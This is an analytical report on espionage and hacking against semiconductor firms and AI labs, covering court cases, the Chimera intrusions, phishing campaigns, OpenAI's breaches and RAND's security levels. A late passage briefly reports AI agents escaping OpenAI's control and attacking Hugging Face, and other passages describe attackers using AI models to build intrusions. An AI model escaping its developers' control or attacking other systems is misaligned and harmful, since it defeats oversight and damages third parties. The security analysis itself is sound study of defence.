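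That court sentenced Ho to five and a half years in prison and Wang to four and a half, and fined UMC NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan’s UMC faces TWD100 million fine in trade secret theft case*. But an appeal court threw out the judgment in January 2022, after UMC settled with Micron. TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022) reports new sentences of one year for Ho and six months for Wang, both suspended, and a payment of NT$20 million by UMC. The appeal court also acquitted Rong Leh-tian, a UMC manager whom prosecutors accused of telling Wang to use Micron's data. Rong's case was before the appeal court again in 2024, according to an order of Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院).

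Export controls hurt Jinhua's business far more than the trial did. In 2018, when its $6 billion plant was within months of full production, the US Commerce Department stopped the company from buying American chipmaking equipment. American and European suppliers and engineers left the city, and Jinhua said the restrictions threatened its existence. Even with what it had received from UMC, Jinhua evidently could not start full production without outside help. Because it lost machines and specialists at the same time, it is unclear how much the specialists alone mattered.

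### Samsung and CXMT

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), another Chinese DRAM company founded in 2016, did reach mass production. South Korean prosecutors say it did so using secrets from Samsung and its Korean competitor SK Hynix. Prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025 and held five of them in custody.

Prosecutors say CXMT began in 2016 by hiring a former Samsung executive who had overseen memory development and making him head of technology development, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. They allege that he offered Korean engineers high salaries to follow him and bring their knowledge. IBTimes UK's *Samsung Execs Charged in Massive 10nm DRAM Trillion-Won Leak to China* reports that he and his associates joined CXMT through a shell company, which would have made it harder for Samsung to see where its staff were going.

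One of the recruits was a researcher who, prosecutors say, copied hundreds of steps of Samsung's process by hand. His notes covered equipment specifications, the order of the steps and ways to improve the yield, according to a Reuters story carried by 96.3 Jack FM. Copying by hand left no download for Samsung's software to detect. Reuters describes the copying as part of his preparations to leave, but Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer accused of leaking 10nm DRAM process data to China's CXMT* reports that it went on for five years. If so, he could have copied a few steps a week without attracting attention.

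The notes described Samsung's first "10-nanometre-class" DRAM, an industry label for chips with features of about 18 nanometres. Samsung invested about 1.6 trillion won, or a little over $1 billion, in the process, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. Prosecutors also say that CXMT's cleanroom staff obtained SK Hynix's process technology through a subcontractor in June 2020. A comparison of CXMT's materials with Samsung's found a 98.2% match, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Independent work is hard to credit for a match that close, though the comparison covered documents, not chips.

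Prosecutors emphasise that CXMT needed only seven years from its founding to mass-produce this kind of memory. That is fast for a new company, but slow for one that allegedly received a detailed recipe in its first year, along with some of the people who knew how to use it. The delay fits the view that a chip factory needs more than written recipes, although CXMT also had to build a factory and buy equipment.

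Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone, about three times what Samsung invested in the process. Any such estimate requires guessing how much CXMT would have sold without the secrets, and lost revenue is larger than lost profit. Prosecutors also say the leak helped China develop high-bandwidth memory, stacked DRAM chips that supply data quickly to AI processors. If so, secrets taken in 2016 still affect how many AI chips China can make a decade later.

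Prosecutors filed the first known charges in January 2024, more than seven years after CXMT allegedly received the notes, though Samsung may have suspected something earlier. They charged Kim, a former Samsung department head who acquired technical data with the help of insiders and was sentenced to seven years in prison. The evidence that Kim leaked technology has therefore held up at trial, while the December 2025 charges are prosecutors' allegations. Neither set of charges depends on the Chinese government having directed the thefts. Local governments were among CXMT's founding investors and so had an interest in its success, but that does not show that they ordered the thefts.

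### The ASML and NXP engineer

On 10 July 2025 the Rotterdam District Court sentenced a 43-year-old Russian engineer to three years in prison for sharing chip technology with someone in Russia. He worked in the chip industry from 2015 to 2024, including for the Dutch companies ASML, which makes machines that print circuits on chips, and NXP, which makes chips. The court did not name him, but The Moscow Times' *Dutch court sentences Russian to 3 years for sharing microchip technology* (2025) identifies him as German Aksenov.

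Aksenov provided files on how to set up microchip production lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-ASML Staffer Gets 3 Years in Jail for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025). The New Times' *In the Netherlands, an employee of engineering companies was sentenced* (2025), citing the court's website, reports that he copied data from the two companies' servers for more than four years and shared information for 18 months. Some of the files had nothing to do with his work. His employers probably did not notice the copying for four years or more, unless someone spotted it early and let it continue.

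The Dutch judges called "giving advice to and sharing technology with Russia" extremely serious, as translated in SpaceDaily's *Dutch court jails 'chip spy' Russian for three years* (2025). The advice may have mattered as much as the files, because someone trying to set up a production line could ask the convicted engineer what a specification meant or which part to tackle first.

It is less clear who benefited. Prosecutors said Aksenov was expected to hand files to an agent of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in Moscow. Earlier press reports claimed he had sold the files to the FSB for €40,000, according to the journalist Lyons. But Euronews' *Dutch court convicts man for sharing sensitive knowledge from tech giant ASML* (2025) reports that the court acquitted him of receiving payment. The published summaries of the verdict describe the recipient only as a Russian citizen or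 a person in Russia. The court gave Aksenov less than the four years prosecutors had asked for, partly because they had not proved financial gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ex-ASML employee sentenced to three years' imprisonment for sharing company secrets*.

The court could convict him without settling the FSB's role because the main charge was breaching EU sanctions, which forbid this kind of technical assistance to people in Russia whether or not they work for the state. Prosecutors only had to show where the help went. Sanctions law is therefore much easier to use than the American economic espionage statute, but a conviction under it provides little evidence about a foreign intelligence service's involvement.

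### Google's phone processors and Iran

In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three Iranian engineers in California with taking secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies. Samaneh Ghandali had been a hardware engineer at Google and her sister Soroor an intern, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, had applied to Google several times without success and worked for another technology company. The secrets concerned Google's Tensor, the processor in its Pixel phones, which is a different chip from the TPUs in Ding's documents despite the similar name.

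The sisters allegedly sent hundreds of files, including trade secrets about processor security and cryptography, to channels on an outside messaging platform. Each channel had one of the three defendants' first names. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*), they later copied Google's secrets to personal devices, to Khosravi's work device, and to Soroor Ghandali's work device at her next employer.

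Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. Prosecutors have not said when the transfers began, so it is unknown how long Google took to detect them. She then signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing confidential outside the company. Ding signed a similar statement that December, so if the allegations are true, two Google employees signed false statements within about four months. If Google had learned by then that Ghandali's was false, it had more reason to suspect Ding's.

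The alleged copying continued after Google caught her. Prosecutors say that over several months she and Khosravi photographed hundreds of screens showing confidential material from Google and his employer. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she took about 24 photographs of his work screen. Someone opened them in Iran on a device associated with her. Photographing a screen doesn't create a file transfer that an employer can log, so revoking her account could not stop it.

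Prosecutors say the defendants moved secrets to Iran, but have not publicly identified anyone there who received them. A person could get the secrets into the country just by carrying photographs of them on a phone. The charges are trade-secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction, not economic espionage. The evidence made public in February 2026 is consistent with a plan to help Iran, but also with three engineers collecting material that might help their careers.

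### TSMC and a supplier from a friendly country

A leak can look similar to state espionage even when no hostile state is involved, as the TSMC case shows. In 2025, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and Apple, found that employees had leaked data about its 2-nanometre process, its most advanced at the time. The data went to the Taiwan subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to TSMC.

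Chen Li-ming worked on yield as an engineer at TSMC before joining the marketing division of a Tokyo Electron subsidiary. Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to choose its machines for more of the etching steps in 2-nanometre production, and from August 2023 Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for data that would help. Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping opened internal documents on their work laptops and Chen photographed the screens with his phone, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). A third TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database he wanted, so from May 2024 he logged in with a colleague's account without the colleague knowing what he was doing, and sent photographs to Chen Li-ming.

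TSMC noticed irregularities and reported them on 8 July 2025, about 23 months after the first requests, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Google took slightly less time to discover what Ding had done. Investigators later found more TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's storage. Lu Yi-yin, an employee of the subsidiary, had deleted images that Chen Li-ming had taken. When they reappeared for an unknown reason, she told her employer, which informed the authorities, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

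Tokyo Electron could use the data without hiring a team from TSMC because it already employed people who design etching machines. It needed to know how its machines performed in TSMC's process and what to improve. Stolen chip data is most valuable to recipients, often suppliers, that are already close to being able to use it.

In April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, NT$30 million more than prosecutors had asked for, but suspended the fine on condition that the subsidiary pay the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Lu had received a suspended sentence, and her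 appeal was still pending on that date.

Nobody accused the Japanese government of wrongdoing. ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* reports that Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the secrets had reached anyone else, and that TSMC agreed. TSMC also said that the subsidiary was not a competitor. Yet Chen Li-ming was sentenced to ten years, while Ho and Wang, who took technology meant for a Chinese state-owned company, avoided prison. Much of the difference is due to a 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act, which punishes theft of Taiwan's most important technologies more severely. The main offence in the TSMC case requires an intent to use those technologies abroad, in any country. Ho and Wang also benefited from UMC's settlement with Micron.

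The law lecturer 章 writes in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (2026) that Taiwan designed its trade-secret laws largely to stop theft by China. But the two prominent TSMC cases of 2025 involved a Japanese partner, Tokyo Electron, and an American competitor, the latter in a dispute over a senior manager. The judge in the Tokyo Electron case said Chen Li-ming was believed to have used his relationships with former colleagues, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. A company that screened its staff only for ties to hostile countries would have had no reason to examine those colleagues.

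## Hackers inside chip companies

A hacker who logs in with an employee's password can reach roughly what that employee can, without recruiting an insider. Hackers stayed inside the Dutch chipmaker NXP this way for about 27 months, longer than it took Google to discover Ding's copying or TSMC to discover its leak. Hackers also spent more than a year inside at least one Taiwanese chip company. Security companies blame both break-ins on a group they call Chimera, which they link to China.

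### The break-in at NXP

In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC, citing several people familiar with the incident, reported that hackers had been in NXP's network from October 2017 to early 2020. NXP makes chips for cars, contactless cards and phones, and it employed the engineer whom the Rotterdam court later convicted of helping someone in Russia.

According to Techzine's *What made NXP so valuable to Chinese hackers?*, the hackers apparently got into NXP with passwords from earlier data leaks at sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook. They got around NXP's second login check, which relied on employees' phone numbers, by changing the numbers. They looked for chip designs and employees' emails, and used ordinary cloud storage services to send out what they found. They came back every few weeks without NXP noticing. If the average gap was three weeks, they made about 40 visits.

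NXP learned in January 2020 that it had been hacked, after an investigation into a hack of an airline. Computable reports that the airline, KLM's subsidiary Transavia, noticed a hack of its reservation systems in autumn 2019. Specialists from the Dutch security company Fox-IT then found connections between those systems and internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. The hackers might have stayed inside NXP much longer if they had left Transavia alone.

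Fox-IT's Christo Butcher told SC Media, in *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms*, that investigators usually find intruders have been present for weeks or months. This group had stayed for up to three years. At one victim, which Fox-IT did not name, the hackers found a document explaining how to log in to the company's network from outside, and logged in within an hour.

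The hackers transferred "large amounts" of sensitive data from NXP, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, but nobody has published a list of what they took, and it is unclear which designs or software it included. NXP confirmed that it had lost intellectual property. SC Media reports that the company had not told the public because it saw little risk of anyone replicating its designs from the data. The memory-chip cases make that assessment plausible, but someone could also use a stolen design to look for ways to break a security chip. NXP supplies components for Apple Pay, and Gerben Everts, the director of a Dutch investors' association, said the damage could be "enormous" if Apple lost confidence in the chips and stopped working with NXP.

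In its annual report for 2019, NXP disclosed "a compromise of certain of our systems" and said it did not believe the damage was material, although it was still assessing how much data was involved and of what kind. A year later, it stated without that reservation that there had been no material damage. In a company filing, "material" means roughly important enough to affect an investor's decision, so a company can lose valuable designs and still truthfully deny material damage. NXP did not identify the intruders or say how long they had been in its systems in either passage. NRC published both details almost four years after NXP discovered the break-in.

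### The break-ins at Taiwanese chip companies

The Taiwanese security company CyCraft had already described similar break-ins in August 2020. Its *Chimera APT Threat Report* covers attacks in 2018 and 2019 on several companies in the Hsinchu Science Park, a centre of Taiwan's chip industry. After the report came out, other companies contacted CyCraft, and its researchers raised their count of targets to more than seven (Chen, Lin and Jiang, in *Operation Chimera*). CyCraft did not name any of them.

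CyCraft described two cases in detail. Company A already paid CyCraft to monitor its network. The hackers were active there on 9 and 10 December 2019 and reached 15 computers, and CyCraft identified the attack quickly. Company B had no such arrangement, and the hackers were inside for more than a year, returning about once a quarter to collect new data. CyCraft dates their activity from October 2018 to November 2019 in its report, but from August 2018 to December 2019 in its slides. The contrast between the two companies suggests that continuous monitoring helps a great deal, though CyCraft sells the monitoring.

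Company B may also have learned of the intrusion from an outsider. According to CyCraft's report, B found suspicious activity while upgrading its network. In the slides, Chen and colleagues say that B had connected its network to a business partner's, and that the partner spotted the activity. Both accounts could be true. The hackers were hard to detect because they had installed a kind of master password on the servers that check logins. Employees' own passwords still worked, so the hackers left little trace except what looked like successful logins.

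CyCraft's C.K. Chen told the journalist Lyngaas (2020) that the hackers attacked the leading company in a market segment, then its subsidiaries, competitors, partners and suppliers. A government that wanted to build up its own industry would have more reason to attack so broadly than a single competitor would.

### Phishing Taiwan's chip industry in 2025

In *Phish and Chips*, the American email security company Proofpoint describes three more groups that targeted the industry between March and June 2025. Their names begin with "UNK_" because Proofpoint has not yet watched them long enough to give them permanent numbers.

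In March, UNK_SparkyCarp sent false security warnings to a Taiwanese chip company, with a link to a fake login page. It had targeted the same company the previous November. In May and June, UNK_FistBump wrote to recruiters at companies that make, package and test chips. It posed as a graduate student looking for work and used hijacked email accounts at Taiwanese universities. Recruiters are good targets because they have to open attachments from strangers. The third group, UNK_DropPitch, approached investment analysts in April and May.

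Proofpoint's Mark Kelly told Reuters that about 15 to 20 organisations faced attacks (*China-Linked Hackers Target Taiwan’s Chip Industry With Increasing Attacks*, Insurance Journal, 2025). The campaigns ranged from one or two emails to as many as 80. Reuters could not determine whether any of them succeeded. Proofpoint did see UNK_DropPitch's operators exploring computers through their malicious software and making typing errors, so at least one copy of the software was running, though possibly on a researcher's test machine.

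Before March 2025, Proofpoint had seen only sporadic targeting of the chip industry, though it mainly sees attacks on its own customers. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had also noticed more of these phishing emails from a few groups, "but not a wide or general phenomenon". It said such groups often target suppliers. In June 2025, a group TeamT5 calls Amoeba phished a chemical company important to chip production.

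By October, UNK_DropPitch was using ChatGPT to speed up its attacks and reach more targets, according to the security company Hive Pro (2025). A language model can help hackers write to strangers in several languages and try to win their trust.

### How firmly the evidence points to China

No court has tested any of these attributions. They come mostly from security companies, which can see the hackers' tools and habits but not who pays them.

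CyCraft's evidence linking Chimera to China was circumstantial. One of the group's tools contained simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China but not normally in Taiwan. The hackers mostly worked Monday to Friday, between 8:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Chinese time. They also used a program associated with Winnti, a hacking group that other researchers have tied to the Chinese state. All three clues could be faked, and the working hours are the weakest, because Taiwan is in the same time zone and a careful hacker would log in while the victim's staff were at work.

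In its written report, CyCraft said only that it suspected a China-based group and suggested that competitors or countries could have had a motive. One of its researchers, Chad Duffy, went further and told Wired that the hack was "very much a state-based attack", as quoted by the blog news technologie 10 (2020).

To connect NXP with Taiwan, investigators had to show that the same group was active in both places. In January 2021 Fox-IT and its parent, NCC Group, published a report on the European break-ins without naming NXP. The two companies had "moderate confidence" that one group was responsible and operated in Chinese interests, according to Security Magazine's *Threat group abuses cloud services, targets semiconductor companies, airline industry*. NRC later identified NXP as one of the victims. Fox-IT has since deleted the report, according to *Hackers spent 2+ years looting secrets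 of chipmaker NXP before being detected*.

CyCraft compared the two sets of break-ins and was more certain. In *Threat Attribution* it expressed "high confidence" that Chimera was behind both, partly because they shared 42 of the 67 techniques it counted. That overlap is weaker evidence than the count suggests, since many of the techniques, such as logging in with a stolen password, are routine. A better clue is that both sets of victims had identical copies of an unusual tool for moving files to cloud storage. But CyCraft warned that Chinese groups share tools, and possibly staff.

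The choice of victims may be the best evidence that the hackers had a government customer. Besides chip designs, the European intruders took airline passenger records, which show who has travelled where. Those records are much more useful to an intelligence service than to a chip company. Hackers working for several clients could also have wanted both, so the evidence is not conclusive.

The Dutch intelligence service AIVD also links the hackers to China, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*. If so, the AIVD would be the only government body among the accusers, and it may know things the companies do not. But the IO+ article is an AI-written summary of NRC's investigation, so the claim needs better support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) lists China as only the suspected sponsor.

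Proofpoint called all three of its groups "Chinese state-sponsored", but published less evidence for this than the phrase suggests.

| Operation | Attribution | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese chip companies, 2018–19 | CyCraft suspected a China-based group | Simplified Chinese and a Winnti program | Other hackers could imitate or share both |
| NXP and other European victims, 2017–20 | Fox-IT had moderate confidence in a group serving Chinese interests | A tool shared with the Taiwanese cases, and an interest in passenger records | The link to the state is an inference |
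| UNK_FistBump, 2025 | Proofpoint called it state-sponsored | A program it had previously seen only from one Chinese state group | Other tools differed enough for Proofpoint to treat it as a separate group |
| UNK_DropPitch, 2025 | Proofpoint called it state-sponsored | A server certificate seen earlier with Chinese state groups' software | Proofpoint could not explain the overlap |
| UNK_SparkyCarp, 2025 | Proofpoint called it state-sponsored | A target that fits Chinese priorities | Proofpoint published no technical link to a known group |

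Chinese hackers probably carried out most of these operations, but it is much less clear from the evidence who ordered them. *Here to stay*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, finds considerable evidence that many Chinese hacking groups have links to the government, though not all have clear ties.

China's embassy in Washington responded to Proofpoint's findings with a general denial that did not address the technical evidence. A spokesperson told Reuters that cyberattacks threaten every country, "China included", and that China "firmly opposes and combats" them in all forms.

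### Signs of interest in companies' plans

Most of the files these hackers are known to have wanted were technical, but they also sought some material that would have revealed companies' plans. At NXP they searched employees' mailboxes, where people discuss products, customers and deadlines long before any announcement. CyCraft's list of material stolen from company B in Taiwan includes a project folder called "Roadmap". A roadmap normally sets out which products a company plans to release and when. CyCraft published only the folder's name, so it is unclear how much of the company's strategy it contained.

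Hackers also targeted lawyers, who often learn of a company's plans early. In October 2024, Proofpoint saw a fourth group, UNK_ColtCentury, try to start conversations with legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organisation by sending them harmless-looking emails. Proofpoint thinks the group meant to send malicious software later.

UNK_DropPitch targeted investment analysts who specialised in Taiwan's chip industry. The group invented an investment firm and wrote to the analysts proposing to work together. Two of the firms it targeted were based in Asia and one in the United States. These analysts have almost no designs to steal, but they talk to executives, suppliers and customers to judge what chip companies will build, how much they can produce and who will buy it. A government trying to predict the effect of export controls could save a lot of work by reading their files.

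A hacker who broke into an analyst's laptop would mostly get informed guesses. Listed companies generally may not give selected analysts confidential information that would move the share price, so the laptop should not contain a chipmaker's board papers. But a good guess can be enough for a rival that only needs to know roughly what is coming. An analyst's email account would also let a hacker write to executives under a name they trust. Proofpoint thought espionage was the most likely motive, although unpublished research could also be valuable to someone who wanted to trade on it.

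Besides targeting finance, the group sent phishing emails to American universities and think tanks in June 2025. Proofpoint traced the group's servers through their similar names. Hackers also targeted experts on AI policy in 2026.

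## Break-ins at AI labs and how well the labs are defended

The public evidence of break-ins at frontier AI labs is much thinner than the evidence from chip companies, and most of it concerns OpenAI. A hacker read OpenAI employees' technical discussions in 2023, and a group suspected of working from China sent employees phishing emails in 2024. In July 2026 three security researchers reached OpenAI's private code in a test. The evidence that a capable state could break into a lab is stronger than the evidence that one has.

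### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of how the company designed its technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. According to The Star's reprint of the story, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the details came from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

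OpenAI executives told staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023, so the company must have noticed it within about four months. The public found out fifteen months after the meeting. The executives had decided against an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to any foreign state, so they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency.

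The Times did not report why the executives believed this. A hacker working for a government would want to look like a private individual, and a private individual can sell stolen material to a government later. The FBI could have compared the break-in with operations it already knew about, which is hard for a company to do alone. Still, no published evidence suggests that a government was involved.

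A forum like this mostly contains research know-how, but people discussing a new technology also tend to mention when they expect to finish it and what the company wants it for. The Times did not say whether the hacker read any such details. The hacker reached the employees' conversations but not the models, which suggests that OpenAI protected the conversations less well. Most companies probably do the same, since a messaging system is useful only if many people can read it.

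### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on how to control future AI systems and later published an essay on lab secrecy. While at the company, he wrote a memo about its security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important research secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he first showed the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent it to some board members too.

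The Times took this incident to be the early 2023 break-in, but the dates fit poorly. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he left just before his "cliff", the date an employee first earns company shares, usually a year after joining. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. If his cliff came after the usual year, he joined no earlier than about April 2023, when executives were already telling staff about the break-in. He may have meant a later incident or misremembered the order of events.

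By his account, OpenAI's leaders were unhappy that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. He says someone there told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. In 2024 a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI security and his loyalty to the company, among other things, and OpenAI then fired him. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information.

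Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it fired him rather than warning him again because of the memo. An OpenAI spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation", and NDTV reports that the company also denied it to Business Insider. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because an earlier warning can make an employer punish a later offence more severely without being the official reason for the punishment, but only the company's records could settle the question.

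The alleged leak is more relevant to a lab's strategic intentions than the memo is, because the alleged secret was what OpenAI was planning for and when. In 2023 Aschenbrenner had shared a document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers, after removing a reference to a planned computing cluster. When he asked OpenAI what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a machine that can do anything a human brain can. Aschenbrenner replied that OpenAI had already publicly announced a four-year planning horizon.

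He says he shared the document from his work account and did not try to hide it. If his version is right, OpenAI took more than six months to notice what it considered a leak of its plans, even though the evidence was on its own systems, and it found the document only when it searched his files.

### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024 the hacking group SweetSpecter sent phishing emails to the work and personal addresses of some OpenAI employees. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached a file, according to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024). An employee who opened it would have seen a list of error messages while the file installed software that let the hackers take screenshots and copy data. After a tip from what it calls a credible source, OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its defences had kept the emails out of their work accounts.

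OpenAI's longer report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), describes the phishing of employees' personal addresses as unsuccessful too, but does not explain how the company knows. A company's email filters do not cover its employees' personal accounts, so OpenAI may have relied on what employees remembered.

Proofpoint's *Security Brief* reports fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it does not name. The hackers wanted to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Proofpoint thought they were probably after unpublished information about generative AI, and it noted a Reuters report of 8 May on US plans to limit China's access to such technology. Proofpoint first saw the malicious file the same day, so the hackers were probably not reacting to the article, though the Chinese government may have expected the restrictions.

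The evidence that the group is Chinese is modest. OpenAI called it "a suspected China-based adversary" based on its source's assessment. Proofpoint cited signs that the operators spoke Chinese and said it had no other evidence to strengthen the attribution. Because Proofpoint gave OpenAI the image of the email, the two companies may be relying on the same evidence. The group's earlier targets were mostly political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, which would interest a government more than they would interest a competitor of OpenAI, but neither company named a Chinese agency.

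The hackers used ChatGPT through the same servers as the phishing campaign, so OpenAI could read what they asked, an advantage few victims have. They wanted help with tasks such as finding software flaws and rewording a job-recruitment message. OpenAI banned the accounts. A more careful group would avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Neither incident at OpenAI is a confirmed theft by a foreign state. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the labs' suppliers may have had as much trouble as OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI's executives decided they did not need to announce the theft of technical discussions, and executives elsewhere could easily have decided the same. OpenAI did not disclose some other security incidents until September 2026, when it also adopted a new disclosure policy.

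### The Hacktron test

In July 2026, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's systems as part of OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported the break-in in September. It is evidence of how exposed OpenAI was, but not of espionage, because the researchers did not work for a foreign government.

The researchers combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum with a weakness in the company's login system, according to The Hacker News (2026). This let them take over several employees' accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and then reach a private collection of code. They went from first look to internal access in less than 72 hours. They spent under $3,000 on AI, according to *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026), and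 OpenAI paid them $6,500.

AI did much of the researchers' work. On 23 July they asked a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, open to vetted security specialists, to write the attack, and it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had found a way in. This sequence comes from 张's *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, a Chinese account of the Journal's story. A defence that holds one day may fail the next because another company has released a better model. A foreign intelligence service could not simply sign up for the vetted version, but the security company ThreatDown found criminals selling access to similar AI tools for as little as $800.

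People familiar with the code told the Journal that it contains OpenAI's most important research know-how but no model weights. The researchers stopped when they realised they might be looking at sensitive material. OpenAI said its records showed only "limited" reading of information about the code and of changes to it. So the test exposed little, but a spy with the same access would have had no reason to stop.

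The employees' ChatGPT accounts could matter as much as the code to someone who wants to know a lab's plans. People use chatbots to draft memos and think through decisions, and an account may keep those conversations for years. An executive who asked ChatGPT to improve a sensitive plan would have left a copy in the account. There is no sign that the researchers looked for such material.

OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after the researchers reported it, by Hacktron's account. It also revoked the affected logins, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The fix was fast, but the researchers had explained the problem to the company. NXP's experience suggests that OpenAI would have taken longer to notice an intruder who kept quiet.

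The episode came two weeks after AI agents had escaped OpenAI's control and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In response to the two events, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that a security review had found several serious problems and that the company had fixed them.

The flawed forum software came from a supplier, Discourse, which repaired it on 25 July. The route may have worked because a public help forum is an unlikely place to look for a lab's secrets. A lab has to check every outside service that shares a login with its internal systems, because an attacker needs only one that the lab has missed.

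### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels for AI labs. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a lab could probably stop from stealing its model weights. To make the attackers' capabilities concrete, RAND gave a rough size for each kind of attack operation.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
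|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

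Attackers' budgets rise unevenly from level to level. An attacker at level 2 has ten times the budget of one at level 1, but an attacker at level 5 has a thousand times the budget of one at level 3. Attackers at levels 4 and 5 can also use a state's other powers, such as intercepting communications, placing agents and protecting its hackers from prosecution. A lab defended to level 3 could therefore be safe from nearly all potential attackers and still be an easy target for the few governments it worries about most.

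AI may have made the budgets in RAND's scale out of date. The Hacktron team took a few days and spent less than $3,000 on AI, which is between the budgets for the first two levels, though the time of its three specialists was worth more than that. This does not put OpenAI below level 2, because the team never reached the weights. But Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, said that until 2025 only a few thousand people could find flaws of this kind, and that AI agents are now letting less skilled people find them. If so, $10,000 buys a stronger attack than it did when RAND wrote the scale.

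RAND designed the levels for weights, and they are a poor measure of how well a lab protects its plans. Many of the best defences for weights, such as limiting how much data can leave a server, work because the weights are one enormous file. They do not protect a sentence that an executive has emailed or told a lawyer. A lab could reach level 5 for its weights and still lose its plans to someone who hacked a board member's phone. Unless a lab has taken separate measures to protect its plans, its level is better treated as an upper limit on how well they are protected than as an estimate.

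### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below Rand's security level 3 (SL-3). Reuters could not verify this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at both companies, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She considers SL-3 well below what a lab would need against China.

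Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. It added that it limits what it publishes about its security so as not to help attackers, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). OpenAI and RAND had not responded to Reuters by 5 December.

An outside reviewer could rate a company's security too low or too high. Anthropic is right that a reviewer can't give a company credit for defences it keeps secret, but the reviewer can't see hidden weaknesses either. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known in early July that the help forum led to the company's private code.

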